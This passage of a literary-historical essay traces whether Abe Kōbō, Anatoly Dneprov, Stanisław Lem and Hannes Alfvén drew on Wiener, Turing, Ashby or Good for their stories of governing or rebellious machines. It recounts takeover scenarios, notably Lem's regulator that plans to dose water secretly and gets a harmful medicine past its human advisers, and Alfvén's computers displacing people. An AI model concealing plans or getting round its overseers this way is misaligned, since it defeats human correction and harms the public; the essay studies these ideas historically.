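If the reported dates are right, Abe had plenty of time to read about the governing machine in Japanese. He may not have needed the Japanese translation, because he knew some German. Itoga records in *An Outline of Abe Kōbō's Reading and Viewing* that Abe quoted a Rilke poem in the original in a 1943 letter. *The Human Use of Human Beings* had been out in German since 1952, though it is not established that anyone in Tokyo had a copy.

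A photograph shows Abe at Japan's public telephone corporation, where he is said to have looked at an early Japanese computer, the MUSASINO-1. Nagano quotes the caption, which describes the visit as research for the novel and dates it to 1959. If that date is correct, the visit probably came too late to matter, because Abe had already written nearly all of the serial and it could have affected only the serial's end or the book version.

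### How much of it resembles Wiener

The most obvious resemblance is a computer that takes in a country's economic figures and predicts what its people will do. But a writer could arrive at this idea by combining computers with Soviet planning. Abe invented Moscow-1 in 1958. The next year, the Soviet army engineer Anatoly Kitov wrote to Premier Nikita Khrushchev about using computers to streamline the economy, according to *Betrothal and Betrayal* (Peters, 2008).

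A better clue is that both the novel and the Dubarle passage that Wiener translated raise the problem that people react to predictions. In the novel, a newspaper columnist asks who would fall into a pit after being told he was going to. Abe's characters partly use one of Dubarle's solutions, secrecy, because the assistants keep the forecast from Katsumi for most of the book.

The machine also has a solution that Dubarle did not consider, which is to allow for the reaction in the forecast. Suppose a city announces what share of drivers will use a bridge, and some of them stay away if they expect a crowd:

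actual share = 80 − 0.6 × announced share (in per cent)

If the city announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent turn up and the forecast fails, but if it announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent turn up and the forecast holds. Abe's machine makes a forecast of the second kind about Katsumi's assistant Yoriki. By Nagano's account, it predicts that Yoriki will commit murder whether or not he knows of the prediction, and he does. Abe could have taken the problem from Dubarle, but he did not find this answer there.

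In the closest match, which is a small one, Wada tells Katsumi that she has been testing whether he cared more about the predictions or the machine, and that he failed. Katsumi here is very like Wiener's engineer with the player piano. The likeness is some evidence that Abe had read Wiener, but much weaker evidence than the duty rosters in the invented French story, because anyone who has worked with engineers may have met a man like Katsumi.

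Wiener thought a machine could rule only people who had become nearly identical, whereas Abe's machine learns one man so thoroughly that it can speak for him. Xu Jinghua's *Reflections on Modernity and Ethics of Science and Technology in Inter Ice Age 4* describes Abe's machine as an idol that people set above their own values. This resembles Wiener's attack on "gadget worshipers", but Wiener published that attack in 1964, five years after Abe's book.

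### Abe's other sources

Abe used the theme before he could have read Wiener in Japanese. His story "The Invention of R62" appeared in the magazine *Bungakukai* in 1953, according to Ghosh Dastidar's study of his robot fiction, and Xie dates it to March. In the story, a company turns a man into a robot, which begins controlling human labour and causes its employer's death. The reported Japanese translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in 1954. Nagano refers to an article on the story by Ogidō Shino, which finds similarities between cybernetics and Abe's science fiction. If those similarities are real, Abe had either picked up some cybernetics from the press, a foreign edition or conversation, or arrived at similar ideas independently.

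*R.U.R.* is at least as likely a source for the revolt. It had been available in Japanese since 1923, and Abe said he had read two huge collections of plays from around the world by the time he left middle school. Itoga identifies these as series of 40 and 43 volumes from the late 1920s. Their contents lists would show whether either series included Čapek's play.

Abe talked mainly about older fiction. In January 1958, six months before the serial began, he took part in a discussion in *Sekai* about satellites, mankind and art. He praised the spirit of invention and discovery in Edgar Allan Poe there, according to Itoga's *Abe Kōbō and Edgar Allan Poe* (2022), which argues that Poe influenced this novel. In a 1962 essay, translated in Abe's *Two Essays on Science Fiction* (2002), he calls Poe the father of modern science fiction and describes the genre as a literature of hypotheses, in which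 an author introduces one new assumption and works out how it upsets everyday life. A machine that predicts everything fits that method well, and the method does not require a source in cybernetics. His preface to the Hungarian edition is also about the future breaking with everyday life, and does not mention Wiener.

Abe was also reading American science fiction. By January 1958 he had called Robert Sheckley the most interesting writer he had so far read in the genre. In Sheckley's story "Watchbird" (1953), flying machines that learn from experience prevent murders by detecting them in advance, then broaden their definition of murder until they stop people from farming and fishing. It is not established whether Abe knew this story, but it combines murder, prediction and loss of control more closely than anything in Wiener.

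Toba Kōji showed in 1997 that the novel also draws on cybernetics and on the theories of the Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko, who claimed that living things could pass on changes acquired from their surroundings. Xie points out that Katsumi's machine spends more time recovering memories than predicting anything, and connects this with Abe's youth in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Abe's father taught at a medical college there whose researchers dissected living Chinese people to study the brain. These dissections may explain the scene with the dead man, which has no equivalent in Wiener, but this is conjecture because Abe made no statement connecting the two.

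The evidence suggests that Abe knew something about cybernetics and may well have read *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but did not need it for the idea of machine control. The best next step would be to look for an essay, letter or library book in which he mentions Wiener before May 1958. English-language writers could not have borrowed from the novel in translation before 1970, the year SF Encyclopedia gives for the English edition.

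### Dneprov's three machines

Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975), a graduate of Moscow State University with a scientific interest in cybernetics, according to Wikipedia's *Anatoly Dneprov (writer)*. An editor's note in his Romanian collection *Factorul timp* (1962) says he was a physicist by profession.

"Suema" (1958), which English anthologies call "Siema", takes its title from the Russian initials for a self-improving electronic machine. An engineer builds the machine to find things out and gives it the means to read, see, speak and move about. It improves its own design, becomes curious about how he works, and tries to cut him open, though it has no grudge against him.

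In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor, Cookling, takes a small mechanical crab to a deserted island and leaves it with a supply of metal. The crab builds copies of itself, which build more. No two are quite alike, and when the metal runs short they begin to take one another apart for material. Cookling planned this because he wants natural selection to produce a perfect weapon that will eat the enemy's tanks and guns. The crabs become larger and fiercer, and one of them kills him for his metal teeth.

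"The Game" (1961) contains no danger. A professor named Zarubin fills a stadium with 1,400 young mathematicians and gives each a simple rule for passing on numbers. After some hours, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. Zarubin concludes that a machine made of parts that understand nothing does not think, however well it imitates thinking. The American philosopher John Searle became famous for a very similar argument in 1980.

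### The Russian dates, month by month

The table shows the number of months between each Russian text and Dneprov's stories. The month "Suema" and "Crabs" came out is not established, so the table allows for any month of 1958. Bibliographies usually place "The Game" in the May 1961 issue of the popular science magazine *Znanie–sila*.

| Text | In Russian | Before "Suema" and "Crabs" (1958) | Before "The Game" (May 1961) |
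|---|---|---|---|
| Two friendly articles on cybernetics | July–August 1955 | 29 to 40 months | 69 months |
| *Automata Studies* | November 1956 (reported) | 14 to 25 months | 54 months |
| *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1958, month not established | Possibly | 29 to 40 months |
| *Cybernetics*, 1948 text | 1958, month not established | Possibly | 29 to 40 months |
| Turing's 1950 paper, with von Neumann's lecture | 1960, month not established | No | 5 to 16 months |

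The two stories of 1958 could have drawn on a translation published that year only if it came out early enough. If a magazine needed three months to edit and print a story, and the story and the translation were each equally likely to appear in any month, the translation came out at least three months before the story in 45 of the 144 possible pairs of months. That is a 31 per cent chance, before allowing Dneprov any time to read the translation and write. If the story appeared in November, a translation published by August would be early enough, and the chance rises to 67 per cent.

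Soviet books and magazines normally carry a small notice giving the dates on which the text went to the typesetter and was cleared for printing. Anyone with the two Wiener translations and the two magazines could check these guesses in an afternoon by comparing the dates. Finding out when Dneprov wrote the stories would be harder, though according to the Romanian note he wrote another, "Shipwreck", in 1958. If he wrote all three that year, he must have worked quickly or already had some of the ideas.

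He could in any case have learned about cybernetics earlier. According to Peters, Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov presented drafts of their article at seminars and conferences for three years before *Voprosy filosofii* printed it in the summer of 1955, alongside Ernst Kolman's "What Is Cybernetics?" In 1956 Kitov published the first Soviet textbook on computers. A Moscow physicist interested in the subject could have followed this work in Russian two or three years before Wiener's books came out in translation.

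### Where "Suema" and the crabs could have come from

*The Human Use of Human Beings* is the only Russian text in the table that could have given Dneprov the idea for the danger in "Suema". In it, Wiener warns against building a learning machine without fixing its limits, which is exactly the mistake Dneprov's engineer makes. But the story could equally be a version of *Frankenstein* with an electronic monster, and Soviet readers had known about rebellious robots since Alexei Tolstoy's play of 1924. Unless the Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared well before the story, the older fiction is the more likely source.

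Dneprov published his story about Suema, a self-improving machine that threatens its maker, before IBM printed Good's lecture in June 1959, so he cannot have drawn on any text in which Good explains the idea. Suema improves only itself, however, whereas Good's machines design successors that design further successors.

The month Wiener was published in Russian matters much less for "Crabs", because neither book yet described machines that reproduce. Von Neumann's lecture did, but it reached Russian readers only in 1960.

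*Automata Studies* is closer to Dneprov's story than it first appears. Cookling's island works like Ashby's intelligence amplifier, by testing what chance produces. Copying errors produce new designs, and the shortage of metal selects the crabs that are best at getting it. Cookling wants a machine that attacks only the enemy, but his test rewards getting metal, and he dies as a result. Ashby does not discuss this danger, which is a good example of Wiener's problem of wishes granted literally.

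Charles Darwin is still a simpler explanation than Ashby, since Cookling talks about natural selection and every educated Russian knew of it. But Darwin does not explain where Dneprov got the machine that copies itself. In October 1956 *Scientific American* printed "Artificial Living Plants" by Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician who had also contributed to *Automata Studies*. Moore proposed machines by the sea that would gather materials from their surroundings and build copies of themselves. This is much closer to Dneprov's island than anything by Wiener. Dneprov could have read the article only in English, unless a Soviet magazine had summarised it.

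### Whether Dneprov read English

There is no known direct evidence that Dneprov read English. He probably read at least some, because a physicist of his generation needed foreign journals, and Russian biographical notices report that he also served in military intelligence. The Western names and settings in some of his stories don't prove that he did, since Soviet authors often placed dangerous inventions abroad, where it was safer to criticise the people who paid for them.

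If he did read English, the lack of a translation is only weak evidence about what he knew. In the earlier example of the French novelist, which used invented figures, learning that no translation was available lowered the probability of borrowing from 50 to 25 per cent, assuming that she read no English. If there had been a 60 per cent chance that she read English, and the lack of a translation made no difference if she did, the probability would have fallen only to about 42 per cent.

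Even if Dneprov could read English, he would have needed permission, a well-placed friend or an institute with a good library to read books in closed collections. Peters says that most Soviet critics of the early 1950s knew only the title of *Cybernetics*. A scientific magazine was probably easier to get than a book the press had attacked by name, which is another reason to take Moore's article seriously as a source for the crabs.

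### "The Game" and Turing

"The Game" is the strongest case of borrowing among the three stories. Turing's paper had appeared in Russian the year before as *Can a Machine Think?*, and Zarubin stages his game to answer the same question. The shared question alone would be weak evidence, because Soviet scientists and journalists were arguing about thinking machines at the time. The games also differ, since Turing's has an interrogator and hidden players, while in Dneprov's the players are the parts of the machine.

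Zarubin makes one much more specific remark, that the only way to find out whether a machine thinks is to turn yourself into a machine and examine your own thoughts. Turing says almost the same thing when he discusses the objection that a machine cannot be said to think unless it has feelings and knows that it has them. He replies that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. He means this to sound absurd, since the same reasoning would stop us from being sure that other people think, but Zarubin treats the idea as a practical suggestion and tries it with a stadium full of people.

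A writer who reached this idea alone is unlikely to have put it so similarly within sixteen months of the translation. Dneprov may also have taken the calculation from Turing's paper, which explains a computer by comparing it with a person who follows fixed rules from a book. The next step is to compare Zarubin's sentence with Danilov's Russian version of Turing's. If the wording is the same, Dneprov had the book or an article that quoted it. If it differs, he may have read Turing in English or heard the argument from a colleague.

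Even if it were proven that Dneprov borrowed from Turing here, the borrowing would concern whether machines can think, not whether they might take control. Dneprov would have answered Turing's question the opposite way, and three years earlier he had already imagined a machine coming at its maker with a knife.

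## Stanisław Lem and Hannes Alfvén: two writers who read English

We don't know whether Dneprov read English, but two other foreign authors of the time certainly did. Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), a Polish novelist and essayist who had studied medicine, published books on cybernetics in 1957 and 1964. Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995), a Swedish physicist, published a novel in 1966 about computers that come to run society. Lem had probably known Wiener's work for at least seven years when he wrote the first of his books, although none of it was yet available in Polish translation.

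### Learning English from *Cybernetics*

From 1948 to 1950 Lem attended a seminar for junior staff at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski, who ran it, wrote to institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books, which Polish scholars badly lacked after the war. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski (2018) quotes an interview with the critic Stanisław Bereś in which Lem said he could not read the books when they came. He began learning English by working slowly through *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs.

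Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in October 1948, and Ziemian (2025) says in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* that the seminar closed in 1950, so Lem probably began reading the book within about two years of publication. Its Polish translation appeared in 1971. *The Human Use of Human Beings* was available in Polish from 1960, and Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from 1961. Lem also read Russian, but the Russian translations of Wiener's two books came out in 1958, a year too late for his first book on the subject.

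Lem gave the interview decades later and may have improved the story, but an incident he recalled in a 1962 essay supports it. He wrote that eleven years earlier, a panel meeting in a Warsaw publisher's café had accused him of smuggling cybernetics into *The Magellan Nebula*, a novel for teenagers. He had tried to hide it under the invented name "mechaneuristics", with good reason, since a Polish dictionary of philosophy still described cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience in 1955. Researchers could use the passages on mechaneuristics to judge how much he knew by the early 1950s without relying on his memory.

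Lem could also learn about cybernetics from Polish sources. In 1954 a Polish philosophy journal printed a set of dialogues on the subject between a supporter and a Marxist critic. Majewski thinks Lem probably read them and may have borrowed their form, though not their content, for his 1957 book *Dialogi* ("Dialogues"). According to the publisher of the English edition, *Dialogues* (2021), however, Lem modelled the book on the philosopher George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous*. Ziemian complains that scholars have hardly studied Lem's contacts with Polish cyberneticians, probably because they assume that he learned the subject from English and Russian authors.

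### *Dialogi* and the sign of a quantity

*Dialogi* is mainly an enthusiast's book, and Lem later said it reflected the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" he had felt on discovering cybernetics. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* calls it "cybernetic sociology", and Lem says in a note to a later book that he used it to discuss how some social structures magnify one person's actions while others damp them. A governing machine would fit into such a discussion, but it is not established whether *Dialogi* contains a takeover warning. The 1957 printing is the one to search, because Lem expanded the book in 1972 and the English translation includes his additions.

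One sentence in *Dialogi* points to Wiener in particular. Lem calls information a child of thermodynamics stood on its head, because it is the reverse of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The two founders of information theory used opposite signs for this:

Wiener: amount of information = −(entropy)

Shannon: amount of information = entropy

Shannon's and Wiener's formulas measure the same thing, which Shannon described as the uncertainty a message removes and Wiener as the order it brings. Lem's sentence follows Wiener, which fits Lem's story about the dictionary. This would be weak evidence by itself, since others had also written about negative entropy by 1957, but such small details can show which book a writer was using.

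### A regulator that does not know what it is doing

The clearest passages about machines that govern are in Lem's second book on the subject, *Summa Technologiae*. Lem starts from the growth of science. He argues that the number of scientists doubles every ten years, so science must eventually run out of people, and he expects the growth to slow within thirty to seventy years. One remedy would be Ashby's intelligence amplifier. If it multiplied a person's intelligence about a hundredfold, its user would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. He adds that such amplifiers would quickly surpass scientists.

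Nobody could write a detailed program for a machine like that, because the program would limit the machine to what its author already understood. The builder would have to accept a "black box" and judge it only by its results. Lem does not find this alarming in itself, because people use their own brains the same way. A man can jump a ditch without knowing the mathematics of jumping. Lem also dismisses a machine revolt as an old myth about the devil, and says no amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He worries about what happens when people put black boxes in charge.

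1. Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in business, had proposed a steel mill that would regulate itself like a living organism. Lem asks whether such a mill may "devour" its competitors to survive. Beer leaves such questions to a board of owners, but Lem replies that the machine would already be making moral decisions whenever it cut wages or dismissed workers. It might even wreck a country's economy by doing its job too well and bankrupting every rival.
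2. To prevent this, the state puts a larger black box above the others. It enforces labour law and fair competition and tries to keep the standard of living high.
3. The larger box calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living. It learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and decides to add it to the drinking water, secretly, because people who knew would drink from wells.
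4. Its designers have foreseen something of the kind. The box must announce its plans, and a board of human advisers can stop them. The board stops this one.
5. Later the box notices that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a popular cure for baldness. The advisers test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility and let the box promote it.

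The box has only found a correlation that helps it reach its goal, which requires no deception and no knowledge of genes. Lem says that after a hundred years the side effect of prosperity might turn out to be a short tail on every sixth child, or a general loss of intelligence, since clever people are harder to regulate.

Lem's story presents a harder form of Wiener's literal-wish problem. The purpose is reasonable, the machine reports its plans and the advisers run their tests, yet the harm still happens. A list of forbidden results would not have helped, because nobody would have thought to include tails.

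The story has a weak point: the box has told the advisers that births fall where people take the medicine, so they could have compared districts with and without it instead of relying on animals. Lem admits that the example is crude, but points to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors had considered safe and that had recently caused severe birth defects. He also has two objections that do not depend on the medicine. A regulator works best if people know only what they need for their own tasks, but people want to understand the whole system they live in. A society's goals also change, so a machine that suits it at first may later work against it. Lem concludes that people could build a ruling machine but should not. He would use computers for separate tasks and for studying society.

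*Summa Technologiae* warns of a machine takeover, although Lem ridicules the best-known version of that warning. His machines gain power because people delegate to them, much as in Butler, and they keep it because nobody can tell which of their decisions to stop.

### What Lem cites, and what came too late

Lem names several of his sources. He refers to the chapter Wiener added to *Cybernetics* in 1961 when he discusses the unforeseen effects of black boxes, and he credits Ashby with the amplifier. He also discusses Turing's 1950 paper, but only to ask how one could tell whether a machine is conscious. In his version of Turing's game, the interrogator talks to the machine by telephone, tells it a joke, and later asks it to repeat the joke in its own words. Turing's players type their answers, so Lem may have been working from memory or someone else's summary.

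Lem calls Beer an American, though Beer was British, and this mistake helps to identify another source. Lem's bibliography lists two papers from *Principles of Self-Organization* (1962), the proceedings of a symposium at the University of Illinois. The same volume contains a paper by Beer on the cybernetic factory, which is very probably where Lem found the steel mill. The American setting would explain the mistake.

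These citations need care, because the English *Summa* is not a translation of the first edition, which came out in 1964. A library record for Lem's *Summa technologiae* (1967) describes a second, expanded edition. The conclusion in the English text is dated August 1966, and one note cites a Soviet journal from that year. The English bibliography also doesn't prove which language Lem read a book in. It lists Pierre de Latil's popular French book on cybernetics under its English title, but that may be the translator's choice. Lem could likewise have read Turing's paper in Russian from 1960. If the Polish text of 1964 gives the title Turing used in *Mind*, Lem probably knew the original, or at least a reference to it.

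In the table, "cited" means that the expanded edition cites the text. Each of these entries still needs checking against the 1964 printing.

| English-language text | Original | In Polish | Could Lem use it for *Dialogi* (1957)? | For the first *Summa* (1964)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's *Cybernetics*, 1948 text | 1948 | 1971 | Yes, read by about 1950 | Yes |
| Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1950 | 1960 | Possibly | Yes |
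| Turing's 1950 paper | 1950 | 1972 | Possibly | Yes, cited |
| Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* | 1956 | 1961 | Possibly | Yes, cited |
| Turing's talk on machines taking control | 1959 | None known | No | Possibly, but no sign of it |
| Wiener's 1961 chapter on learning machines | 1961 | 1971 at the earliest | No | Yes, cited |
| Good's anthology chapter | 1962 | None known | No | Possibly, but no sign of it |
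| Good's essay | 1965 or 1966 | None known | No | No |

The dates of the Polish translations alone would wrongly suggest that Lem could not have drawn on Wiener for *Dialogi*. They would also suggest that *The Human Use of Human Beings* was the only book by Wiener he could have used for *Summa*, but the one he cites is *Cybernetics*.

He may well have used both. Ziemian considers *The Human Use of Human Beings* very important for Lem's fiction, and the book contains Dubarle's argument that a governing machine would work best if most people did not know what was happening. Lem's black box likewise could not succeed if it informed people. But that also follows directly from his example, since nobody would willingly drink the water. The likeness makes borrowing somewhat more probable but is far from proof.

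Good's essay cannot have influenced the first edition of *Summa*. It could in principle have influenced the second, because Lem was still working on that in August 1966. The sentence about amplifiers leaving scientists behind needs checking against the 1964 text, because if it is already there, it cannot have come from the essay. Lem attributes the idea to "many cyberneticists" and does not mention Good or list him in the bibliography. He also does not say in this passage that each amplifier would design the next.

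In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) quotes a passage that shows Lem knew about perceptrons, the subject of Good's IBM report of 1959. This is hardly evidence that he had seen the report, because anyone who followed cybernetics could have read about perceptrons elsewhere.

Lem had about four years to find the 1959 memoir containing Turing's talk, and his English was good enough to read it, but a copy would have had to reach Kraków. Lem's bibliography has 42 entries and includes Turing's paper but not the memoir. Where he discusses Turing, he doesn't mention machines taking control. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there was a 10 per cent chance that he had seen the book, and a 50 per cent chance that he would have mentioned it if he had. The lack of any mention would then lower the chance that he had seen it to about 5 per cent. At present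 nothing suggests that he knew the talk, though his letters or the accession registers of Kraków's libraries might still show that he did.

### How Alfvén's computers take over

Hannes Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970, published *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* in late autumn 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. It was later translated as *The Tale of the Big Computer*. The narrator looks back from the far future on the history of the Earth, in which humans were a detour that nature needed to produce computers. The artist Anna Lundh writes in Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer* that the narrator turns out to be a computer, though SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* allows that it may be a person.

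The computers take over in stages, and people have a good reason for each one.

1. The first computers make calculation easier, and people use them to automate more and more of society.
2. A machine called the Teletotal combines telephone, radio and television. The Minitotal, which people wear like a wristwatch, keeps them in constant contact with a central computer that stores all information. Surgeons then implant the Neurototal in a nerve, which connects the brain to the network directly.
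3. Computers now run most of society, but officials still compete for power. Society has become too complicated for human brains, and a small human error could set off a chain of failures.
4. It does. The power fails all over the world at once. Nobody knows how to supply food, water or electricity without computers, and most people die.
5. The survivors rebuild their civilisation from what they find in archives and museums. They decide that the safest way to prevent another disaster is to keep people out of the most important work.
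6. The computers learn to repair and copy themselves, and solve society's remaining problems. At the end they are considering whether to keep human beings, perhaps out of nostalgia or as a reserve in case of another disaster.

The fifth step is the most original. Alfvén's survivors conclude that the human part of the system failed, so they remove it, though one might expect people to want less dependence on machines after such a disaster. Their decision is reasonable from an engineer's point of view, but it leaves nobody able to take over if the computers fail again. The computers seem to understand this better than the survivors did, since they keep people partly as a reserve.

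### Butler, Wiener or Good?

Alfvén's novel is closest to Butler's *Erewhon*. Alfvén's fourth step is very nearly the sudden loss of all machines that Butler's professor imagined. In both books people give way to the machines one improvement at a time, and there is no revolt. But the Erewhonians destroy their machines to save themselves, while Alfvén's society draws the opposite lesson from its dependence. Alfvén could have reversed Butler's ending on purpose, or he could have reached the same starting point by thinking about a power cut.

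Wiener's influence is harder to see. In *God & Golem, Inc.* he attacked managers who are impatient with human unreliability, and Alfvén's survivors act on the same impatience. But the novel's plot, as Lundh describes it, has no real equivalent of the monkey's paw. A human error causes the disaster, whereas Wiener feared machines that carried out their orders perfectly.

The case for Good is weakest, because the computers in Alfvén's novel rise gradually and no first machine sets off an intelligence explosion. They do copy themselves, but that idea need not come from Good, since von Neumann and Wiener had both described machines that reproduce. The English-language text of the 1960s closest to the novel's outlook is probably Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, which is just as calm about machines succeeding people.

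Alfvén is known to have acknowledged other sources. His daughter Inger, a writer, had asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son. His first draft was a stiff conversation between two engineers and a woman, and she told him to try another approach. He then remembered an old, unsuccessful German novel, which Triple Canopy does not name, and took from it the idea of a history written in the future. He had also read Orwell and Huxley, but disliked the way such writers mixed science with fiction. None of this explains where he got the idea of the computers. He may have named Butler or Wiener in the novel, in his letters or in the interviews he gave after newspapers discovered his identity.

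Swedish newspapers are another possible source, though perhaps a minor one. Ilshammar, in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, finds that Swedes regarded the computer as a harmless tool for engineers in the first half of the 1960s and came to see it as a threat only in the second half. Alfvén's book came out near the time of this change, so it may have helped to start the debate about that threat more than it drew on it.

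### The rule for readers of English

Alfvén wrote scientific books in English, including *Cosmical Electrodynamics* (1950), and worked at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The reported 1952 Swedish translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* is therefore little evidence of when he could first have read the book. Someone who reads English can read a book as soon as they can get the original, which is usually some time after publication but can be decades before a translation appears.

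Translation dates are weaker evidence of borrowing when a writer could read English. For the invented French novelist, who read no English, the existence of a translation doubled the odds of borrowing. But if every physicist who borrowed from Wiener had access to the original, and so did 90 per cent of those who did not borrow, availability would raise even odds only to about 1.1 to 1.

The case must then rest on three other kinds of evidence. A citation is the best, provided that it comes from the right edition. Lem's account of the dictionary proves that he had read *Cybernetics*, but without his references to Wiener and Ashby we could not tell that he used it years later. Library evidence, such as accession registers, date stamps and letters like those Choynowski sent to America, can show that a book had arrived. Distinctive details can connect two texts without a citation, as Wiener's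 minus sign and Beer's supposed nationality do in Lem. So far Alfvén's novel has yielded no citation of an English-language warning and no detail as distinctive as these, so borrowing remains possible but unsupported.

Dates can still rule out late texts as sources. Alfvén wrote his novel in a few summer months, presumably in 1966 but possibly in 1965. The boy's date of birth would help to settle the year, since he was five when his mother asked for the story. Minsky's article of September 1966 came too late in either case. If Alfvén wrote the novel in 1965, Good's essay almost certainly came too late as well. If he wrote it in 1966, the next step is to find the date stamp in the Royal Institute's copy of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, where Good's essay appeared.
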